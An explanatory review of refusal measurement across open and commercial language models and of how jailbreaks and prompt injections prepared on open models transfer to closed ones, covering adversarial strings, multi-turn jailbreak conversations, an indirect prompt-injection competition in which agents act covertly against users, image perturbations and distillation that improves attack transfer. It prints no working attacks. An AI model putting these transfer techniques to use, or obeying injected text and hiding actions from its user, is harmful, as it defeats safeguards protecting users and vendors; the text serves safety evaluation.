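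Suppose an open model and its commercial relative each refuse 300 of 1,000 borderline requests. If their refusals were unrelated, both would refuse about 90 of the same requests. $\kappa$ can be calculated for refusals as it is for mistakes, using refusal rates in place of accuracies. Chance agreement is then 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. If both models refuse the same 195 requests, they treat 790 of the 1,000 alike, and $\kappa$ is (0.79 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.5. The commercial model then refuses 65% of the requests that the open model refuses, compared with 30% of all requests. That would be useful to know, but refusal rates alone don't reveal the overlap, and neither do attack success rates.

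Unrelated models can have similar patterns of refusal but very different refusal rates. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts sorted into tiers of risk. Grok 4.20 rarely refused the benign prompts, yet its pattern of refusals resembled that of four much stricter Anthropic models, because all five refused more as the risk rose. DeepSeek R1, an open model, refused a different subset of the prompts, and its pattern correlated negatively with that group's. *RefusalBench* concludes that safety evaluations should report how well a model separates the tiers as well as how often it refuses, because ranking models by refusal rate can put them in the wrong order.

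A comparison also depends on what counts as a refusal. In a test of ten models that handle images and sound, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that open models such as Qwen2.5-Omni often refuse explicitly and stop, while closed ones such as Meta's Muse Spark tend to warn about the harm and suggest something safer. A script that searches for "I'm sorry" would count only the first kind. The researchers therefore counted any answer that withheld the harmful help as a refusal, and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. GPT-4.1 agreed with human reviewers in 93.8% of cases on whether a response was unsafe. Qwen2.5-Omni and Muse Spark come from different companies, so the difference in style may come from the companies rather than from whether the models are open or closed.

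### DeepSeek R1: censorship in the weights and in the service

DeepSeek released R1 as downloadable weights in January 2025 and also offered it through its own chatbot. Users soon noticed that it would not discuss certain Chinese political topics. These refusals are a natural experiment because most other models discuss the same topics freely, which makes the censorship easy to tell apart from ordinary safety training.

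Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, set out to isolate it. An existing collection of 1,156 sensitive prompts turned out to be unsuitable, since OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of them, mostly because they were harmful in themselves. So the researchers built their own:

1. They took 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, from an archive kept by the news site China Digital Times, and used them to draw up 96 sensitive categories.
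2. They collected questions in these categories from Reddit and Twitter, and had GPT-4o write more.
3. They dropped every question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B flagged as unsafe.
4. They kept the questions that R1 censored, 10,030 in all.

R1 normally reasons at length before it answers, but it skipped the reasoning on these questions, which makes the censorship fairly easy to spot. In 97.3% of cases it gave a stock answer praising China or its government's position, and in only 2.7% it explicitly refused, so counting only refusals would miss nearly all of the censorship.

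Running R1 on one's own hardware removes DeepSeek's filters, system prompts and account rules, so any censorship that remains must come from the weights. Naseh and colleagues report that censorship does remain, and that to their knowledge R1 was the first model to carry this kind of censorship into private use. Earlier cases had mainly involved web-based chatbots.

This shows that at least part of the censorship is in the weights. The rates in *R1dacted* do not separate that part from any censorship added by DeepSeek's service, so they do not show how much more the chatbot withholds. Measuring that would require sending the same prompts to the chatbot and the downloaded model. If the chatbot blocked a question that the downloaded model answered, the cause would be a filter, a system prompt or a different version of the weights. If both censored the question, the weights would be enough to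 explain it, though a filter might also be blocking it in the chatbot.

DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training, also showed this behaviour, giving a stock answer to 12.9% of the same prompts and refusing 0.5%. The researchers used V3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which may apply its own filters, but a Microsoft filter is unlikely to write answers praising the Chinese government. So most of this censorship presumably comes from V3's weights too.

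V3 censored 13.4% of the prompts and R1 censored 100%, but the comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers selected the prompts that R1 censored. The selection matters little here, since on a fresh set with 30 questions per category, R1 censored every question in 66 of the 96 categories and more than 90% in 86. V3 and R1 differ greatly in what they censor, even though they share a developer and much of their training.

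Six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts. To see whether distillation can pass on censorship, Naseh's group added censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples and trained a Qwen model on them. With 30 such answers, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores on mathematics and science hardly changed. The most likely explanation for the six models' low rates is therefore that DeepSeek's distillation data contained very few censored answers. A distilled model can match its teacher closely in ability and have almost none of its refusals, or nearly all of them, depending on a few dozen training examples that outsiders never see. This uncertainty also applies to other distilled models, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer.

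### The same weights at different hosts

The same weights can behave differently when a company serves them through an API. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied hosted open models in the last quarter of 2025. Of 29 providers, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1. Listed prices were usually close to the developer's, but speed, maximum conversation length, supported interfaces and error messages varied enough to change how applications worked. The researchers' team runs a service that measures and routes such requests, so they have an interest in finding that hosts differ, but the finding is plausible.

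They name safety wrappers and compression as things that can vary, but they measured neither refusals nor whether the weights were the same. Gao's group tested the weights in 2024 and found that 11 of 31 Llama endpoints differed from Meta's. A comparison of one open model's refusals across many hosts would supply the missing refusal data, and it would be cheap to run.

Li and colleagues describe hosts that can fail with wrong status codes or empty error messages. In a safety test, an assessor can easily mistake such a failure for a block. Researchers don't agree on how to treat an empty reply. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) counts it as a refusal, to allow for filters in the vendor's API. *Harm or Humor* (2026), which asks models to recognise harmful jokes, records it as a verdict of "harmful", which made little difference there because fewer than 1% of replies were empty. *UniSAFE* (2026) separates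 system-level refusals, where the service returns an error or nothing, from model-level refusals, where the model itself writes that it declines. An assessor needs this distinction to know which safeguard acted.

Refusals that come from the weights are harder to distinguish from those added elsewhere in the access path when both arrive as ordinary text. Anthropic's models refused far more of the biology prompts in *RefusalBench* than any other provider's. *RefusalBench* attributes this to the whole access path rather than the weights, partly because very different prompts seemed to receive the same few template refusals. That may well be right, but uniform wording is weak evidence on its own. R1's explicit refusals also follow a template, and they come from the weights. When Naseh's group replaced ten varied training answers with one fixed refusal sentence, the share of Taiwan questions that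 the model censored rose from 82% to 98.5%, so models evidently learn stock phrases easily.

The cleanest way to rule out a vendor's hidden moderation as the cause of a refusal is to run an open model on one's own machine. *0%, 45%, or 99%* ran three open models locally for this reason, alongside five commercial APIs. Open image-generation models, though, may not refuse requests at all. In *UniSAFE*, the commercial models declined unsafe requests and showed signs of a working safety filter, but none of the open models did either.

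### What to test on the download and what on the service

Some safeguards pass a request to another model instead of refusing it. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, used Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 through a gateway that recorded which model served each request. The service passed at least one request to Claude Opus 4.8 in 27.6% of 801 trials, compared with the 20.9% that Anthropic reports for the same benchmark. Opus 4.8 did all the work in 12.9% of trials. Organisations that Anthropic has approved for security work get a more permissive route, so two customers who send the same prompt can face different safeguards.

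| Safeguard | What the download reveals | What only the service reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | How the released weights treat each request | Whether the commercial weights draw the line elsewhere |
| Obedience to system prompts | How well the weights follow a text the assessor writes | The effect of the vendor's own instructions |
| Filters | Nothing | Blocks, errors and empty replies |
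| Rerouting to another model | Nothing | Which model answered, if the service reports it |
| Rules for particular customers | Nothing | Differences between accounts |

An assessor can make the open and commercial models' results comparable by sending both models the same prompts, several times each, with the same system prompt where the service allows one. Recording the host, account type, date and raw status code also helps, because a vendor can change any of the service's safeguards at any time.

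How the models are related affects what the assessor can conclude when their responses differ. If a host runs the published weights unaltered and the assessor controls the system prompt, a request that the downloaded model always answers but the service blocks is good evidence of a filter. If the commercial model has different weights, as o4-mini does, the same result could equally come from stricter refusal training. An error code may then reveal a filter, and a change of model name may reveal rerouting, but if the service returns an ordinary refusal, only the vendor can say which safeguard produced it.

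## Attacks prepared on open models and tried on closed commercial services

To attack a closed model such as GPT-5 or Claude, an attacker can practise on an open model, which may share only a developer and a tokenizer with the target, or nothing that anyone knows of. Published success rates for attacks prepared this way range from 0% to 90%.

### Strings that worked on GPT-3.5

The belief that attacks transfer easily from open to closed models comes largely from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023). Their program used an open model's weights to search for a short string, usually gibberish, that made the model less likely to refuse a harmful request. They prepared strings on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco and reported that these also worked on closed models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If that held in general,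 anyone with modest computing power could prepare attacks on almost any commercial model.

But Vicuna was unusually similar to those targets. Its developers had trained it on conversations between ChatGPT and its users, so it was partly a distilled version of the model under attack. That training may explain some of the success on GPT-3.5, and attacks prepared on a model without it might do much worse.

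In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested the general claim on 13 open models. They used 25 harmful requests to prepare three strings on each of three sets of source models, then measured how much each string raised a target's rate of harmful answers. The strings worked on some targets that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers. On the six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, whose safety training also taught them to prefer some answers over others, the average rise was close to zero. Two other attack methods also transferred inconsistently, and worst to these six.

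Strings didn't transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, which share a developer and a tokenizer. The failure to transfer from the 13-billion version to the 7-billion version is weaker evidence, because strings prepared on the 13-billion version raised that model's own rate by only 4 points on average, so there was little effect to transfer.

The two studies are consistent. When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original scoring, they got similar results on the models both studies had used. They also tried Llama 2 7B, which the earlier study had not reported on, and saw no transfer. The 2023 results came largely from targets that were easy to attack. Meade's group also ran the strings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but drew few conclusions from the results, because OpenAI may have patched the models against known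 strings and outsiders don't know which filters it uses.

Later methods have improved a lot on GPT-3.5 and very little on newer models. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, prepared strings on Vicuna-7B and tried them on four closed models:

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' method | 30% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
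| TAO-Attack | 82% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

On Vicuna itself, these methods succeed on 98% and 100% of requests when they tailor a string to each one. An attacker can therefore succeed almost every time on the source model but rarely on GPT-4 Turbo. Both GPT models come from the same developer, so a source linked to one OpenAI model may be of little use against the next.

### Conversations found on gpt-oss-120b

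Jailbreaks in ordinary language have transferred much better than gibberish strings, presumably because every capable model interprets their meaning the same way, while a gibberish string depends on the quirks of one network. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) used a program that writes simulated conversations leading up to a harmful request and keeps improving the ones that come closest to working. The program needs only the source model's answers. With up to 100 attempts per request, it got a nearly complete harmful answer from gpt-oss-120b on 90% of 50 test requests. When asked directly, the model refused or gave nothing as harmful.

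The researchers took the 40 conversations that had drawn the most harmful answers from gpt-oss-120b and replayed them unchanged on five closed models. GPT-4o-mini gave a nearly complete harmful answer in 90% of the conversations, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash in 70% each, Claude Opus 4.7 in 17.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 15%.

OpenAI's own models were therefore not clearly more vulnerable than others. The attacks succeeded most often against GPT-4o-mini, but that is a small and fairly old model. They succeeded equally often against GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, in 28 of 40 conversations each. With only 40 conversations per model, a measured rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 82%, so the study could easily have missed a ten-point difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

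In *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that write several candidate answers and keep the best one. They prepared prompts on four open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 27B, and tried the successful ones on five closed models. Prompts prepared on Llama had the highest average success rate. OpenAI's o3-mini was the most resistant closed model, and attacks on it succeeded at most 34% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the least resistant.

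Nahin and colleagues attribute the ranking of source models to how hard each one was to attack. In one of their two set-ups, the method succeeded on 99.5% of requests to Qwen3 8B but only 46.5% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. By this reasoning, a search on Qwen can stop at a weak prompt because that is enough to succeed, while a prompt that gets past Llama is more likely to work on other models. The explanation is plausible, but four source models are too few to establish it.

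### The prompt-injection competition

Much more data is available on prompt injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. In each of 41 scenarios, an AI assistant was doing an ordinary task, such as sorting email or fixing code, and the attacker controlled one passage that it would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the assistant took the attacker's chosen action and gave its user no hint of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

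The organisers then picked 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each model and scenario, and ran them against all 13 models and two further ones. (Three models on the original list and one of the additions can't read images, so they faced only 2,449.) Some of the results, sorted by the model on which the attacks had first succeeded, were:

| Attacks that had succeeded on | Number | On Claude Opus 4.5 | On other models |
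|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | about 12% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks developed on the most robust models transferred best to other models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack which gets past strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how most models follow instructions. Part of the pattern would arise even without a shared weakness, because an attack that beats the hardest target was probably a strong one to begin with.

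The competition's "source" is also less clearly defined than in the other studies, because participants could switch freely between models. Someone may have developed an attack on a weak model, refined it on several more and finally submitted it against Claude. The organisers acknowledge that this may inflate the transfer figures. A single participant wrote a whole family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

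The last row of the table matters most for an attacker who can practise only on open models. Qwen3 VL was the easiest target in the replay and fell to 53% of all the attacks, but attacks that had succeeded on it did not work on Claude Opus 4.5. The organisers published 95 of them because these had worked on none of the closed models. But several other closed models were much easier to attack. Amazon's Nova 1 Premier fell to 51% of the full set and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 45%.

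The competition also allows a comparison within one vendor. Attacks from Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on at least 12% of tries against Opus 4.5, and probably exactly 12%, since Opus was the hardest target. The highest success rate on Opus for attacks from an OpenAI or xAI model was 5%. The difference looks even larger when attacks from all the other models are pooled. Of all 2,679 attacks, 2.5% succeeded on Opus, or about 67. At least 22 of these came from Opus itself and roughly 18 from Sonnet, which leaves at most 27 from the other 2,485 attacks, or about 1%.

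This may well be a vendor effect, but Sonnet's robustness could also explain it. Sonnet was the second most robust model in the competition, so attacks that work on it should transfer well to any target. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 was nearly as robust, with attackers succeeding on 1.3% of attempts compared with 1.0% for Sonnet, yet attacks that worked on Haiku succeeded less than 10% of the time on Opus. A shared vendor therefore doesn't guarantee the level of transfer seen from Sonnet. All three Claude models are closed, so an outsider couldn't have practised on Sonnet's weights.

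### Pictures that a model describes wrongly

High transfer rates for images often refer to a different kind of failure. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) alter a photograph so slightly that people hardly notice, to try to make a model describe a different photograph. They prepare the attack on three open versions of CLIP, a program that turns images into lists of numbers and is not a language model. They adjust the photograph until its numbers resemble those of the other photograph.

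Yuan and colleagues tried 1,000 pairs of photographs on 15 models from seven vendors, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The model under attack described both the altered photograph and the one the attack was meant to make it see. GPT-4o then rated how similar the two descriptions were, and a rating above 0.5 counted as a success. The new method beat the strongest earlier one on every closed model, including by 12.3 points on Claude Opus 4.6 and 10.0 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, they had switched off one component of the earlier method to keep the comparison even, so its full version might have done better.

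An attack that makes a model mistake a cat for a bus reveals very little about its refusal training, because describing a photograph is a harmless request that doesn't test whether the model will refuse. The mistake can still matter, for example if a company uses the model to screen uploaded pictures. An attack that uses an image to extract forbidden instructions has to change whether the model refuses as well as how it interprets the image. Success rates for misidentification attacks therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how often attacks that seek forbidden instructions succeed.

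The competition's eight computer-use scenarios are closer to a safety failure. The assistant worked from screenshots that contained the attacker's text, and an attack succeeded if it led to a harmful click or page visit. Participants succeeded on 16.2% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% against Claude Opus 4.5. They attacked each model directly, so these figures measure how exposed the models are but not how much practice on an open model would help an attacker.

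### Why the published rates disagree

The table below sets some of the results side by side.

| Study | Attack | Source | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Added string | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% |
| Xu and colleagues | Added string | Vicuna-7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 8% |
| Nahin and colleagues | Reworded request | Llama 3.1 8B | o3-mini | 34% |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | Simulated conversation | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | 70% |
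| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | Simulated conversation | gpt-oss-120b | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Prompt injection | Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |

The type of attack, the choice of target and the target's age clearly explain a good deal of this. The competition's attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is biased against Gemini 2.5 Pro, because 344 of the attacks were chosen for having worked on it. But even if all 344 worked again, about 37% of the others must also have succeeded against it, so most of the improvement looks real.

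Studies also differ in which attempts they count. Participants in the competition succeeded on 8.5% of their attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the 45% comes from replaying only attacks that had already worked somewhere. The 70% for GPT-5 is also a share of preselected attacks, in this case 40 conversations chosen for their success on gpt-oss-120b. The TSR would be lower because it counts every attack prompt, including those that fail on the source. Success rates for preselected attacks are useful to an attacker with a stock of tested prompts, but a vendor estimating how often random attempts succeed needs the rate across all attempts.

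An attack's success rate depends on the number of attempts, on both the source model and the target. On the source, the conversation-writing program succeeded on 40% of requests to gpt-oss-120b after 10 attempts and 90% after 100. On the target, most of these studies appear to have replayed each attack once. A single replay is a noisy measurement, since the organisers of the competition found that attacks often failed when rerun on the same model they had worked on. It also understates what a persistent attacker could do, because an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in five independent tries. In the competition, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but with 12,000 attempts, participants succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

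How answers are judged can change a result even more. The conversation study scored answers from 0 to 5 and counted 4 or higher as a success, with a 4 meaning instructions that a competent person could complete with modest extra work. If only a 5 counts, the success rate falls from 70% to 17.5% for GPT-5 and from 70% to 22.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. (The published breakdown for GPT-5 adds up to 39 conversations instead of 40, which hardly affects this.) The judge was gpt-oss-120b, which was also the source model. Goel's group found that language models tend to favour answers from models that make the same mistakes as they do, so this judge may have been a little too generous or too harsh with OpenAI's models in particular. The researchers leave checks by people and other judges to future work.

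The competition counted an attack as successful only if the model took the harmful action and also met other criteria, such as hiding the action from the user, which lowers the reported rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but met the other criteria in only about half of those. The organisers also disabled step-by-step reasoning on most of the models, so customers who leave it on may see somewhat different rates. Replayed attacks succeeded against Moonshot's Kimi K2 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it.

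Finally, the organisers asked vendors to turn off any filters they normally run, so the competition's figures describe models without part of their usual protection. The other studies sent their attacks through public APIs, where the vendor's filters may have been active. Claude Opus 4.7 flatly refused 26 of the 40 replayed conversations. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues credit Anthropic's safety training, though their data can't rule out a filter. The competition makes their explanation more likely, because Anthropic's models were also the most robust there with filters off, although the attacks were of a different kind.

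An active filter also doesn't guarantee a low attack success rate. In one of the two set-ups, the prompts that Nahin and colleagues prepared on Llama 3.1 8B got past four widely used filters about 82% of the time on average. A vendor's own filter may be better than these four, but outsiders can't measure that without attacking the service.

### Whether a shared developer helps the attacker

None of these studies isolates what an attacker gains by practising on an open model from the same developer as a current commercial target. The conversation study comes closest, since it tried attacks from gpt-oss-120b on GPT-5, but it didn't try attacks from any other open model on the closed models. Nahin's group tried prompts from Google's open Gemma 3 on its closed Gemini 2.5 models, but they discuss the robustness of the source models and don't separate out the effect of a shared developer. Gemini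 2.5 Flash was the most vulnerable target overall, so even a high success rate for Gemma's prompts on Gemini wouldn't show that the shared developer mattered. The competition included open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Moonshot but no closed model from any of the four. None of the jailbreak or prompt-injection studies here tried attacks from an open Qwen model on Alibaba's closed Qwen-Max.

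It's tempting to read the equal rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash as proof that a shared developer makes no difference. But GPT-5 may simply be the more robust of the two, with the family connection making up for it. To find out, one needs a second open source $u$, unrelated to either target, and the comparison

$$\text{family effect} = (r_{\text{oss}\to\text{GPT-5}} - r_{\text{oss}\to\text{Gemini}}) - (r_{u\to\text{GPT-5}} - r_{u\to\text{Gemini}})$$

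where each $r$ is the success rate of attacks from one source on one target. The first bracket is 70 − 70 = 0. If attacks from the unrelated model succeeded on, say, 45% of tries against GPT-5 and 65% against Gemini, the second bracket would be −20 and the family effect 20 points. Nobody can calculate it from the published figures, because the second bracket is missing.

The same calculation is possible for the open models in the conversation study, since the researchers tried attacks from each of them on the other three:

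| Source | On Qwen3-8B | On gpt-oss-20b | On Llama 3.1 70B | On gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 16% | 64% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | – | 70% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 8% | – | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70% | 72% | 46% | – |

Attacks from gpt-oss-120b succeeded 72% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 70% on Qwen3-8B, while attacks from Llama succeeded 8% and 92% of the time on the same two models, respectively. The family effect is therefore (72 − 70) − (8 − 92) = 86 points. It is 74 points with Qwen as the unrelated source and Llama as the unrelated target. For attacks from gpt-oss-20b on gpt-oss-120b, the two calculations give 28 and 16 points.

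The higher figures probably exaggerate how much better attacks transfer between close siblings. The larger gpt-oss model was the hardest of the four to attack, so attacks prepared on it may be stronger in general, and stronger attacks have the largest advantage on a resistant target like gpt-oss-20b, where weak ones fail. Still, all four results suggest that close siblings share weaknesses that unrelated models don't.

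OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models together and trained them with the same methods, but GPT-5 is less closely related to them, and its refusal training may be quite different. The effect on GPT-5 could be anywhere from none to the large one seen between the two gpt-oss models. Replaying attacks prepared on an equally robust open model from another developer against the same five closed targets would narrow this range, and it would take only a few hundred queries once the attacks exist.

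## What predicts whether an attack will transfer

The two gpt-oss models seem to share weaknesses that unrelated models lack, but they also have the same developer, tokenizer and training methods, so we can't tell from their results which of these matters. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026) proposes an explanation that doesn't depend on who made the models. Each layer of a model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Prompts that the model treats as similar get similar lists. If a jailbreak works because of how one model represents the request, it should also work on other models that represent requests similarly.

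### Measuring how alike two models are

The researchers borrow a measure that compares neighbours. Both models read the same harmless prompts. For each prompt, one then finds the other prompts whose representations are closest to it, and counts how often the two models agree:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{neighbour links found in both models}}{\text{neighbour links found in at least one model}}$$

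Suppose there are only five prompts, each representation is a single number instead of thousands, and only the nearest neighbour counts. Three invented models might look like this:

| Prompt | Model A | Nearest | Model B | Nearest | Model C | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boil an egg | 1 | loaf | 10 | loaf | 1 | list |
| Bake a loaf without an oven | 2 | egg | 30 | egg | 6.5 | loop |
| Write a birthday poem | 4 | loaf | 60 | list | 5 | loaf |
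| Sort a list | 7 | loop | 80 | loop | 2 | egg |
| Fix a program whose loop never ends | 8.5 | list | 95 | list | 7.5 | loaf |

Models A and B share four links and differ only in the link for the poem. They have six distinct links between them, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. B's distances are about ten times larger than A's, but only their order affects the similarity. Model C seems to arrange prompts by length instead of subject. It shares one of nine distinct links with A, a similarity of 0.11, and none with B.

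The real calculation used 10,000 prompts and 100 neighbours for each, according to the study's preprint, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025). The effect sizes below also come from the preprint unless otherwise stated. A similarity of 0.28 means that two models agree on about 44 of a prompt's 100 neighbours on average, and 0.42 means about 59. Two models that arranged the prompts at random would agree on about one, for a score near 0.005. The researchers rarely saw a score above 0.5.

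The measure works for models of different sizes and with different tokenizers. It requires access to each model's internal representations, so a vendor with both sets of weights can calculate it, but an outsider can't do so for a closed target. The researchers used the layer 80% of the way through each network because it predicted transfer best. Choosing the layer this way probably makes their results look slightly better than they would on new models.

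### Twenty models and two million answers

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 attack prompts. They then collected ten answers to each prompt from every model, about two million in total. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and useful).

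An attack's strength on the source model was the average of its ten scores, and its success on the target model was the highest of the ten. Three answers scoring 0.9 and seven scoring 0 would give a strength of 0.27 on the source or a success of 0.9 on the target. An attack counted as successful on the target if its highest score there was at least 0.5.

For nearly one attack prompt in five, the scores of the ten answers ranged from 0 to 1, so a single replay can easily miss a working attack. In a talk on the accepted paper, Angell (2026) said that even ten answers are far too few to find rare failures, such as a harmful answer that comes once in several thousand tries.

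The researchers then asked how well an attack's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that failed. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source doesn't help predict success, and 1 means that every successful attack was stronger on the source than every failed one. They calculated AUROC for all 380 ordered pairs of models and averaged the two directions for each pair, which left 190 values.

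The more alike two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair had a low AUROC, but many dissimilar pairs also had a high one, so a low similarity score doesn't rule out transfer. Angell described the correlation as loose in his talk. It was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, which makes 15 pairs. Four of these pairs come from the same family, and with so few points, the trend line could depend heavily on those four.

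AUROC can be high even when few attacks transfer. Suppose only 1% of attacks succeed on a target model, and these are the ones that were strongest on the source. The AUROC would be close to 1, but the transfer success rate (TSR) could not exceed 1%. When AUROC is high, an attacker can use strength on the source to choose which attacks to try first, but can infer little about how many will work. This distinction matters here because success rates in the study were fairly low, according to Angell.

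Angell and colleagues found that persona-style jailbreaks, which use ordinary language to give the model a role or a reason to help, transferred far more often than jailbreaks that disguise the text with a cipher. They suggest that ordinary language relies on what models have in common, while a cipher depends on the quirks of one model. Part of the difference may simply be that some models can't decode the text, so they can't give a harmful answer to it. Either way, the finding fits the contrast between simulated conversations and gibberish strings on closed models.

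Two other studies support a link between internal resemblance and transfer. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied models fine-tuned from a Llama 2 chat model. It reports that a predictor using the parent's representations could tell with about 75% accuracy which jailbreaks would work on a derivative it had never seen. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested attacks that alter a language model's internal numbers directly instead of its input text. These jailbroke the model they were made for but failed on others. Between models that read images, such attacks could transfer when the models arranged their representations similarly enough. Text attacks transfer more easily because every model receives the same text, whereas each model converts images into numbers in its own way.

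The similarity measure can miss differences in safety training, which matters a great deal for commercial variants. A listener at the talk pointed out that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet only the trained version refuses harmful requests. Angell agreed that one could construct such a case, but replied that harmless prompts make for a harder test of the hypothesis, so a correlation found with them is stronger evidence. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but all 20 models had been through safety training, so the finding that very similar pairs always show good transfer applies only to pairs in which both models have had it. Meta reportedly gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release. The model is probably very similar to the closed Muse Spark 1.2 by this measure, but the score would not reflect the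 extra training, which is the difference an assessor most needs to know about.

### Making one model resemble another

Pairs from the same family were more alike than pairs from different families, but they also tend to share training data and safety methods, and any of these could cause transfer. To separate these possible causes, Angell and colleagues used distillation to make unrelated models more similar. They trained a student on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, then checked whether jailbreaks transferred better from the student (the source model) to the teacher (the target).

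| Teacher (target) | Student (source) | Rise in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.14, from 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.10–0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.10–0.12 |

The teacher received no harmful requests. The student itself generated the refusals in the training data, which were included because training only on harmless answers made it stop refusing. Most of the rise in similarity came early in training. When the researchers distilled one Llama model into another, similarity hardly changed, presumably because the two models already had so much in common.

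Transfer improved in all three pairs. For the fixed collection of 33 attack types, the gain was modest and grew with model size. The gain was larger for strings prepared on the student's own weights. Angell put the relative increase at almost 50% in one case and higher for the larger models. This is much better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves.

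The distillation experiment still doesn't prove that similarity caused all of the improvement in transfer. The researchers measured transfer only on attacks that were strong against the student, and distillation can change which attacks those are. Suppose 100 attacks are strong against the original student and 40 of them work on the teacher, a rate of 40%. If distillation makes the student resistant to 20 attacks that also fail on the teacher, 40 of the remaining 80 work on the teacher. The rate rises to 50%, even though no additional attacks work on the teacher.

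A well-known persona-style jailbreak worked very well on Qwen 2.5 7B and poorly on Llama 3.1 8B. After training on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen began to refuse that jailbreak too. Angell showed this for only one attack type and warned against drawing bold conclusions from it. An attacker who uses such a student wastes fewer attempts on attacks that will fail against the target. An assessor also benefits, because the student better predicts both what the target resists and where it is weak.

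A useful control would be a student trained on a third model's answers. If attacks from that student also transferred better to the original target, extra training in general would explain part of the gain. When a listener raised a similar possibility, Angell said he wasn't sure the evidence could distinguish it from his own explanation.

### What ordinary answers give away

If the result holds for commercial models, a vendor can't prevent this kind of copying by refusing harmful requests. Refusals keep dangerous content out of the student's training data, but the ordinary answers are enough to make the student resemble the teacher. An input filter wouldn't block 52,000 questions about cooking, grammar and spreadsheets, and account monitoring would have to rely on the volume and pattern of the questions rather than their content.

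A student model can help attackers even if its developer has no interest in jailbreaks. A company that trains a model on a competitor's outputs to copy its abilities is doing roughly what Angell's group did. If the company then publishes the weights, attackers may get a better source model for the competitor's service than they had before. The competitor has no control over that release and may not know about it. Vicuna, which Zou and colleagues used as a source for attacks on GPT-3.5, is a plausible early example.

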